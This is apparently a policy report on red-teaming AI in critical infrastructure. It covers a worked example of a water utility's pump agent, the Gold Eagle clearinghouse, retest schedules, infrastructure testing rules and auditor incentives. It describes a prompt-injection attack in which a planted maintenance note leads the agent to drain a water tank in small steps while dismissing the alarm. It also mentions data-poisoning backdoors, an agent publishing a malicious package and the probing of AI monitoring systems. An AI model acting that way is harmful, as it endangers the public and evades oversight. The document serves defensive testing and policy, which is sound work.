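Operational technology, or OT, is the computing that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Some AI systems can affect that equipment much more directly than others. An agent with access to the controls can open a valve by itself, while a tool that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand can't operate a breaker, and a person reads its forecast before anything happens.

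Testers of the forecasting tool would corrupt its inputs, perhaps the weather feed, and see how wrong the forecast could get before anyone noticed. Suppose false temperatures make the tool underestimate electricity demand by 15%. If the grid company keeps spare generating capacity equal to 20% of demand, the error is expensive but doesn't cause blackouts. If it keeps only 10%, the same error could. A tester who has only the model can't tell which would happen, because the model makes the same mistake in both cases.

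In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published guidance for operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to learn the risks of AI, consider whether a particular job in the plant needs it at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes for any AI they install. Leaving AI out where it isn't needed is the cheapest of these measures, because it leaves no AI system to attack. The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary, and operators need some expertise to follow it.

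Testers also have to look at the outside code that an AI system uses. The opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026) argues that nearly all of the year's incidents with AI agents came through the software supply chain, the ready-made components that programs download and run. This was true of at least one of the test incidents, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package and fifteen real systems ran it. An agent that a utility tested thoroughly in March could be different in April because one of these components has updated itself.

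### A water utility's agent, from threat model to repair

Suppose the water utility likes its chlorine assistant and buys an AI agent to run its pumps overnight, when nobody is at the plant. The agent reads the storage tank's water level, the electricity price and the maintenance notes, then sets the pumping rate by itself. The utility has learned to put a hard limit around an AI system, so the pump controller rejects any command that changes the rate by more than 10%. The numbers in this example are invented.

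**Threat model.** The list of attackers still includes the contractor with a grudge, who can file notes. The utility adds an outsider who has broken into the tank's level sensor and a supplier whose update carries malicious code. The attacker's goal this time is to empty the tank, which would leave the town without tap water or working fire hydrants. Writing down that goal helps testers remember to look for a slow series of ordinary commands as well as a single, obviously dangerous one.

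The testers connect a copy of the agent to a simulation of the plant and, if the utility owns one, a spare controller of the same type, and stay away from the live pumps. For exercises against AI developers, Banerjee and Aarne propose that testers start with full access and knowledge of the defenses, then lose some of these advantages in each later round. The same order would work here. The utility's testers would begin by feeding the agent any input they liked and finish with only what the contractor has. Testing on a copy is safer but less realistic, a tradeoff Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge in their own proposal.

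In the first round, the testers make the sensor report a full tank when the tank is half empty. The agent slows the pumps, as it should when the tank is full, so a test of the model alone would count this as correct behavior.

In a later round, the testers get the same result with a maintenance note claiming that the sensor has been reading too low since last week's repair and that the tank has plenty of water. The agent acts on the note and repeatedly cuts the pumping rate by 10%. After 12 cuts, the rate is 0.90^12, or 28%, of what it was. The controller accepts every command because each one is within the limit.

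The town uses 50,000 gallons an hour overnight, and the pumps normally replace all of it. At 28% they supply 14,000, so the tank loses 36,000 gallons an hour. If it holds 300,000 gallons at that point, it is empty in a little over eight hours, and the plant is unstaffed for twelve. The low-water alarm goes off, but the utility has put the agent in charge of night alarms, and the agent dismisses it because the note already contains an explanation for the low sensor reading.

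The test report might state that 6 of 40 distinct misleading notes emptied the simulated tank, that the contractor's ordinary access was enough to file them, and that no one would have received a warning. This is much more useful to the utility than a report stating only that 15% of the misleading notes fooled the model, because it identifies the alarm as part of the problem.

Most of the repairs are outside the model. A controls engineer adds a rule that the agent can't reduce pumping by more than 30% in total during one night unless a person approves. Even if an attack succeeds, the pumps still supply at least 35,000 gallons an hour, and the tank has 120,000 gallons left after twelve hours. The utility also sends night alarms to a person's phone and installs a float switch in case the sensor reading is false. The switch is a mechanical device that moves with the water and starts a backup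 pump when the level gets too low. The developer can train the next version to rely less on notes that contradict a sensor, but the town's water supply doesn't have to depend on that training.

In the retest, the testers rerun the six notes, write new ones, and attack the sensor again. They also simulate a burst water main, which gives the agent a good reason to cut pumping quickly. If the new rule keeps the agent from doing so, the utility needs an emergency procedure that a person can start within minutes.

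The exercise could still miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that somebody has planted in the model and that only a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase, sets off. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant one in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Testers who don't know the phrase will almost certainly never type it, so q in the detection formula is practically zero and extra attempts hardly help. The float switch and the 30% rule still work, since neither depends on why the agent misbehaves. For the same reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring AI systems in use and limiting what they can do on their own, even after they pass their tests.

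Many utilities would have trouble completing this process. A small one may have no controls engineer, or its supplier may refuse to provide a copy of the agent for outside testers to attack. Some controllers are decades old and execute any properly formatted command without requiring a password, and their manufacturer may no longer exist to add a new rule. A utility can put a small filtering computer in front of such a controller, but someone has to install and maintain it. For a town with two people on its water staff, the best fix might be to let the agent recommend a pumping rate and have a person set it.

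### The model as a finder of flaws

Defenders can also use a model's hacking ability, by having it attack ordinary software such as a hospital's database or the program engineers use to log in to a pump controller. A law that required developers to red-team their AI systems would not by itself produce any of this work, because here the AI does the testing rather than being tested.

The model reads the program's code or probes a running copy, reports a suspected flaw, and tries to write an attack that proves the flaw is real. A person checks the result. The software's maker then writes a patch, and every operator that uses the software has to install it. Project Glasswing was meant to give selected organizations a head start on this work. Epoch AI's mixed verdict on Mythos is relevant here because defenders need two abilities from a model. Writing working attacks can help separate real flaws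 from false alarms, but defenders also need a model that finds flaws other tools would miss.

How much this testing protects a utility depends on every step from finding a flaw to installing its patch. Suppose a model finds 90% of the serious flaws in a program, people confirm 90% of those, the maker patches 80% of the confirmed ones, and a typical utility installs 30% of the patches. The utility ends up protected against 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30, or about 19%, of the serious flaws. A model that found all of them would raise this to only 22%, while doubling the share of patches the utility installs would raise it to 39%.

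Infrastructure operators have good reason to install patches slowly. An office computer can restart overnight, but a treatment plant may have to stop a pump, and a bad patch could keep it stopped. The utility therefore waits for planned maintenance. If maintenance comes every 90 days, a patch released on a random day waits 45 days on average. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software during that time to see what the maker repaired. If they need two days to build an attack, the utility is exposed for about 43 days on average. Equipment that its maker no longer supports stays exposed until someone replaces or isolates it.

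Finding more flaws can therefore make a utility that is slow to patch less safe for a while. Flaws are still worth finding, since the attackers in the Amazon case needed only 11 minutes to find one themselves. But operators need an early warning and something they can do before the patch is ready, such as disconnecting a controller from the internet.

### The federal clearinghouse

If hundreds of organizations point similar models at the same popular software, many of them will find the same flaws. A volunteer who maintains a free program could receive fifty reports and have to read them all to learn that they describe one bug. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.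 The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that participants don't duplicate work. It is also supposed to find and confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute patches.

The deadline was July 2. On July 14 the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, saying it had already begun to take in and rank reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that Treasury hosts it, with help from CISA, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Morris's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that AI companies and open-source maintainers are also involved.

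SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that, at the launch, the administration hadn't named the agency that would run Gold Eagle from day to day, or explained how the initiative would protect sensitive data or fit in with CISA's existing programs. The article also described Gold Eagle as mainly coordinating repairs, without ordering companies to make them.

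CISA released the Gold Eagle software on August 14. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that the software takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE, the platform that CISA already used to handle such reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes VINCE to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The case then follows the usual process described in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the maker of the affected software and the person who found the flaw, so that users get clear instructions when they learn of the flaw.

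For the water utility, this could mean fewer and better warnings. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*) that sharing information this way could especially help small operators and local governments, which may lack the means to find new flaws themselves. That seems right about the warnings, but the utility still needs somebody to act on them.

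Several security specialists doubt that a shortage of reports was the problem. Practitioners quoted by Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, expected Gold Eagle to do little for the bottleneck in repairs. Luta Security's critique, *Gold Eagle: All that Glitters is Not Patched*, argues that the government and most private organizations still lack the basic processes for dealing with reported flaws. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. The arithmetic above supports the critics. If a typical utility installs 30% of its patches, better sorting of reports helps mainly by getting the patches for the most dangerous flaws into that 30%.

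Companies also have reasons not to share what they know. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by admitting a flaw in its own systems. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had little detail about what protection they would get, and that they might hesitate most when a flaw has no fix yet. Other operators most need a warning about those flaws. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), existing legal protections for sharing were authorized only through September 30, 2026, so a company thinking of joining in July couldn't count on them after that date unless Congress acted.

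A store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target. The Congressional Research Service warned of this in July, before Gold Eagle had a name, and found that Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that by December, leaders of four federal financial regulators were defending their security practices before a House committee after hackers had breached a Treasury system. The article doesn't connect the breach to Gold Eagle, but a company would probably consider the breach when deciding whether to send Treasury details of a flaw it can't yet fix.

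Gold Eagle's results so far are hard to judge. Within about ten weeks of the order, the government announced it, opened it to reports and connected it to VINCE. Neither the White House announcement nor the accounts of CISA's August release give the number of flaws repaired because of it. A useful measure would be the time from a report to the day most affected operators have installed the fix, compared before and after Gold Eagle began. The number of reports would show little, since it will rise anyway as models improve.

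Gold Eagle is one of several such efforts. Wiley lists an effort by the Linux Foundation to secure important open-source software with AI, another by the Open Secure AI Alliance, and a California program, announced on August 10, to defend the state's infrastructure. In October the federal Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, agreed to commission a report on AI risks that will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

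Operators still have to work out what each warning means for their own equipment, however many clearinghouses there are. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial systems, expects Gold Eagle to reduce duplicate reports and unhelpful alerts but not to relieve operators of this job. A serious flaw in a controller is urgent if the controller runs a town's only main pump, but the patch can wait if the same model only waters the office lawn.

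## How often a system should be tested again

Suppose the water utility's pump agent passes its retest in March. The result applies to the agent and its connections as they were in March, and to the attacks known then. All of these will change, so the utility has to decide when to bring the testers back.

### Why a result goes stale

The most obvious change is a new model. The developer replaces the model but keeps the product name, and the agent may now react differently to a misleading maintenance note. A newer model isn't always safer, as AISI found with Mythos 5.

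Each new round of training also gives attackers another chance to plant malicious text, and a clean test of an earlier model is no evidence about text added to the training data since. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 frontier models in which larger models learned malicious behavior from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

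The agent can also change while its model stays the same. Every new data source gives an attacker another place to leave a false message, and every new tool is something else the agent can misuse. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents writing a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. One finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third does the calculations. Most of the paper is about a future in which such networks reach general intelligence, but a utility could face a small version of the problem now. If the pump agent starts exchanging messages with the electricity supplier's agent, testing the two separately will miss what they can do together.

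Attackers also learn new tricks. One published in June may work on an agent that hasn't changed since March, so the utility can't keep its test result current just by refusing updates. Staff also find new uses for a system. A night supervisor who likes the agent's summaries may start asking it which alarms can wait until morning, which the March testers had no reason to try. Doing so would undo the repair that sent those alarms to a person.

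In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and each finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The utility's report could state that the result covers one version of the model, three named data sources, and an agent with no authority over alarms. The supervisor's new habit would then invalidate the report, but only if someone noticed the habit.

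### Calendars, triggers and constant testing

Testing on fixed dates is the easiest rule to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare two dates. The utility can also budget for the test and book the testers in advance. But if the developer replaces the model the day after a yearly test, the new one runs for almost a year before anyone tests it. The rule also requires the same expensive test when a system hasn't changed.

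Under the second design, events such as a new version, a new use, an incident or a new attack technique trigger a retest. This focuses testing on systems whose risk has probably gone up. Incidents at other companies should also count, since Anthropic found its own incident only after OpenAI disclosed one.

Deciding what counts as an event is difficult. A developer that wants to avoid a test can call every update minor. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the utility may not know it has changed, so the contract has to require notice of changes. Some changes also have no clear starting date. Tomašev and colleagues say the abilities of connected agents might grow gradually, and suggest watching the trend as well as setting thresholds.

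In the third design, software attacks a copy of the agent all the time, and people run a larger exercise now and then. Every night the software could replay each attack that ever worked and try variations. If an update brings back an old flaw, the utility finds out by morning. But software that generates attacks the same way every night will keep missing the same flaws. The human testers look for attacks the software hasn't tried and add any that succeed to its collection.

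Brundage and colleagues propose combining all of these, with scheduled reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, event-triggered reviews for new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. A combination also makes more sense for the utility than a single design, since testing on a schedule at least catches the changes that nobody reported.

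### The interval and the number of open flaws

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose tests come every T years and each has a probability d of catching a given flaw. A flaw that appears at a random time waits T/2 on average for the next test. It takes 1/d tests on average to catch it, so after that first test it lasts another 1/d − 1 intervals. The average time it stays unfound is therefore

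T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

When d is 50%, the average wait is one and a half times the interval between tests. If four new flaws arise each year, the average number open at any time is four times the average wait in years.

| Time between tests | Average time a flaw stays unfound | Flaws open at any time | Flaws open if each repair takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 4.5 years | 18 | 20 |
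| One year | 1.5 years | 6 | 8 |
| Three months | 4.5 months | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The model assumes that flaws appear at a steady rate, that only tests find them, and that a flaw missed by one test is no harder to catch in the next. The third column also assumes that the utility repairs a flaw the day it learns of it. The last column allows time for repair, which reduces the benefit of shorter intervals. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests cuts the number of open flaws by 75% if repair is immediate, but by only 56% if repair takes six months.

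Repeated blind spots are worse. Suppose every test catches the same half of the flaws and misses the rest. The average d is still 50%, but the missed flaws accumulate at two a year. After five years there are ten, whether the utility tests every quarter or every year. More tests of the same kind won't find them, though a new team with a different threat model might.

The timing of tests matters as well as their number. If flaws arrive with quarterly updates and the utility tests each update before switching it on, half of the new flaws never go live. Average exposure falls from 4.5 months to T(1/d − 1), or three months, with no extra tests, which is a good argument for having updates trigger tests.

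### Rules for the grid, banks and nuclear plants

Regulators have required periodic security testing of some infrastructure for years. They didn't write these rules for AI agents, but the rules show how a legal duty to retest works in practice.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the North American power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires assessments both at fixed intervals and when certain events occur. A grid company must assess the vulnerabilities of its high- and medium-impact computer systems at least every 15 months, but a review on paper is enough. At least every 36 months, it must actively probe the high-impact systems, using either a close copy or, with precautions, the real system. A new high-impact system needs an active assessment before it goes into service,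 with exceptions for like-for-like replacements and emergencies. The company must also check its high-impact systems for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

FERC approved this version in March 2026, and it takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The version in force until then, CIP-010-4, has the same 15- and 36-month intervals.

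None of this is red teaming, because nobody has to play the attacker. The standard also fits AI poorly, because it requires testing before a change only if the change alters a cybersecurity control, such as password rules or network access. Switching to a new model that is easier to fool with a maintenance note might not alter any of those controls. The grid company must write a plan to address the weaknesses it finds, with a completion date, but the standard sets no maximum time for repairs. Companies keep the results as evidence for auditors and don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws each round of assessments catches.

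The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is much closer to red teaming. All but the smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Clearing houses and securities depositories must also check for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy an application. The FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, adds larger changes, incidents and upgrades as triggers for testing.

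Firms that the authorities select, such as the largest banks, must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This is a red-team attack on live systems, modeled on the attackers the firm is likely to face. A supervisor can ask for it more or less often. A firm that uses its own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test, which helps it avoid missing the same weaknesses each time.

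The European Union spells out how such a test must run in a separate regulation. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and follows at least three scenarios, and the firm's defenders don't know about it. Testers who get stuck can ask for help from the few insiders who do know. The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and within ten weeks of it they and the defenders replay the whole attack together. The firm later has to give the authorities a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, who will fix it and when.

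It is too early to judge the results. The detailed rules took effect in July 2025, and the first tests are due by January 2028, according to BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, the compliance notes of a company that isn't subject to these tests. A firm that completes a test gets an attestation from the authorities, but this confirms only that the test followed the rules, so a bank could do badly and still receive it.

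US nuclear plants have the longest record of repeated testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks on them since 1991. Every three years, an NRC team studies each plant's defenses and designs attacks on their weak points, with help from US special operations troops. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while guards with simulated weapons try to stop it.

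The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, at power plants and one fuel facility. The defense was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Since 2018, the defense has been ineffective in zero to two exercises a year, and the NRC rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance. The details are in a nonpublic annex, so outsiders can't check the reasons for those ratings.

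These results suggest that most plants can carry out their defense plans when they know an exercise is coming. The results can't show how much the exercises contributed to this ability, because there is no comparison group of plants without them. The exercises have at least exposed failures, which the plants then had to correct.

The NRC's inspections, not counting its mock attacks, produced 41 cybersecurity findings at power plants in 2025, out of 61 security findings of all kinds. Findings across all the facilities fell by 48% from the year before, while the number of inspections fell by only 10%. Security may have improved, but the drop could also reflect less thorough inspections, since from June 2025 inspectors have checked only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performs poorly.

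In April 2026 the commissioners voted to change the program. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) moves cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. By the formula, a flaw that only these inspections would catch will last 50% longer on average, whatever the value of d. After the current three-year cycle, the plants will run the mock attacks themselves and the NRC will observe. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised security inspections will need about half the resources they used to, and that their basic goals haven't changed.

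Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist, called the new exercises a "stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He sees a conflict of interest in letting plant managers test their own defenses. The concern is reasonable because managers gain nothing from an attack plan that embarrasses them, but the NRC's observers could catch some of the worst cases.

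The commissioners also agreed to change how the NRC describes the outcomes. Its staff had argued that labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" encourage a win-or-lose mentality, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. Without those labels, plants may be more willing to attempt hard scenarios, but the public will find it harder to compare future results with those since 2018. A law that sets only the interval would allow all of these changes.

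### Keeping up with AI releases

AI models change faster than fences and guard posts, for which a three-year interval makes some sense. AISI was testing Mythos 5 within four months of the limited release of Mythos Preview. If the water utility's supplier moved to a new model every four months, a full test every three years would cover only one model in nine, and a yearly test would cover one in three.

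The European type of test is also slow compared with AI releases. The attack lasts 12 weeks and the follow-up can last another ten, which is about five months in total. The supplier might replace the model before the bank's defenders have finished reviewing the attack on it.

Running such tests more often would be expensive. BAUER GROUP's notes give a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 per test, but no basis for the figures. As a rough guide, a test every three years would cost €50,000 to €167,000 a year. Quarterly tests would cost €600,000 to €2 million a year, which few towns could pay to check one pump agent.

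There may not be enough testers, either. The European rules normally require a manager with at least five years of experience in such testing and two more testers with at least two years each. If a team spends 12 weeks attacking and four weeks writing its report, it can do about three tests a year. Testing 300 utilities every three years would take about 33 such teams. Quarterly tests would take 400 teams, or at least 1,200 people, and leave each utility a week between attacks. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly but worry about quality. Even the NRC uses contractors to support its cybersecurity inspections, and the commissioners have asked its staff whether the agency could bring that work in-house by 2029.

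If tests are weak, splitting the same effort into more frequent tests barely shortens the time a flaw goes uncaught. Suppose a utility's yearly test has a 50% chance of catching a flaw, so the flaw lasts 18 months on average. If the utility spreads the same number of independent attempts over four quarterly tests, each has only a 16% chance, and the average wait is still more than 17 months. The extra setup work could easily cancel that gain. If the yearly test catches 95% of flaws, splitting it helps more, cutting the wait from 6.6 months to 4.2. A utility with weak tests therefore needs to do more testing or improve its tests before it schedules them more often.

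Sharing tests would lower their cost. DORA lets several financial firms that rely on the same technology supplier test it together in one pooled test. Ten towns that use the same pump agent could do the same and pay once for human testers to attack the shared product. Each town would still have to test its own sensors, alarms and staff, since a pooled test wouldn't show that one town lets the agent control its night alarms.

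On a workable schedule, the water utility would replay old attacks on a copy of the agent every night and bring in human testers before a new model or tool goes live. Once a year, a team new to the system would attack a simulation of the whole plant. The supplier would have to let the utility keep the old model until the new one passes. Delaying an update also carries a risk, because the update may fix a flaw that attackers already know about.

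## Who does the testing, and who pays them

The water utility now has a testing schedule but still needs testers. It could rely on the developer's own team or a contractor the developer hires, or ask for a test by an independent verification organization or a government agency. These testers differ in what they get to see and in what they stand to lose by reporting a serious flaw.

### Four kinds of tester

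| Tester | Access | Skill | Speed | Secrecy | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Nearly everything, from the start | Knows the system well, but may share its builders' blind spots | Fastest | No outsider learns anything | Its employer wants to release the product |
| Contractor the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Specialists in attack | Weeks, often to the developer's deadline | The contract often limits what it can publish | It wants to be hired again |
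| Independent verification organization | Whatever the law or the developer grants | Depends on the standard for approval | Slower, since both sides must first agree on access | Can give the developer a full report and the public a summary | Small, if someone else chooses and pays it |
| Government staff | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | Can use classified knowledge of real attackers, but pay limits hurt recruiting | Depends on staffing | Security clearances, and results the public may never see | No client to please, but open to political pressure |

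A developer's own team has the best view of its system, but the developer may not act on the team's findings, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. In-house teams may also not know how good their checks are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reviews its training exercises for any that might teach a model to seek power. Anthropic hasn't measured how well the review works, and some bad exercises got through.

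According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside testers typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who gets access and in what form. An outside tester therefore depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing, even if someone else pays for the test.

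Two trials in 2026 put outsiders inside developers' offices, with access closer to an employee's. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. Being on site evidently didn't give them enough access. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

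The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such testers, and Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. But the developers still choose the testers. Independent verification organizations are supposed to remove that choice, and several states passed laws on them in 2026. However, many of the bodies needed to certify, pay and supervise these organizations don't exist yet, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

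Government testing depends heavily on budgets. Britain's AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, several times CAISI's $10 million. An agency with few testers has to choose which models to examine, and may not have time to test the AI agent that runs a water utility's pumps.

### Levels of assurance

The meaning of a clean report depends on what the testers could check. A tester who spent three weeks sending prompts to one model can't tell whether the developer has a more dangerous model it didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers, which differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

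| Level | Time and cost | Evidence the auditors need | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; its written-out reasoning; the company's own statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the paperwork |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in anything they didn't sample; secret training runs |
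| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Tricks that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

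At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's tests instead of only reading about them, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At OpenAI, an AAL-2 audit might have found the logs that showed agents using a message board, if its sample included them, while an AAL-1 audit would have had little reason to open them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organizations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get some of the resulting work.

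One weakness of the scale is that it combines time, access and breadth in a single level. METR's work at Anthropic had unusually deep access but lasted three weeks and covered one subject, so it doesn't fit any level neatly. A report should give all three separately. The levels are also designed for companies that build frontier models, and few towns could pay $300,000 to have a pump agent examined. A utility could rely on an audit of the developer to cover the model and spend its own money on testing the plant.

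### When the tested firm picks the tester

Suppose a contractor charges $500,000 for a test and hopes to do four more for the same developer. A harsh report that loses the client costs the contractor $2 million in future fees. Even without a bribe, the contractor has a financial incentive to describe a serious flaw as a minor one.

Finance had this problem before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Many of the top-rated securities were backed by risky mortgages and collapsed with the housing market.

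A developer can shop around for a favorable report even if every tester is honest. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that hires three testers, working independently, and publishes only the best report has a 66% chance (1 − 0.70^3) of getting at least one that misses the flaw. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research showing a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, where Meta privately tested 27 variants of its model before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, trying 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. If developers had to register every test before it began, outsiders could at least ask what happened to the unpublished ones.

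A sponsor can also see the test questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems weren't told until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This made the score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

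### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the payment problem comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who cheated, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

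Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Each plant in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, whom it couldn't replace. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

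Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. Because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

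In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few plants with very high readings, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings.

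The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors were paid centrally but not assigned at random, plants could still shop for a lenient one, and without back-checks an auditor could take the fee and invent the readings.

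In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state, using software that assigns auditors to plants without input from officials. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the findings also informed guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### How far Gujarat's lesson carries over

The main lesson should carry over to AI, because testers want to keep their clients whatever those clients make. The Gujarat case also suggests that accreditation alone isn't enough, since the auditors there were already certified when they filed the false readings.

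Back-checks are harder to copy in red teaming. Two chemists who sample the same pipe within a few days should get similar numbers, but two honest red teams can find quite different flaws in the same pump agent. A second test is still useful for estimating how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all flaws. If its 10 flaws are about half, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 different flaws between them, which leaves about four that neither found. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for any team to find, as they often will be.

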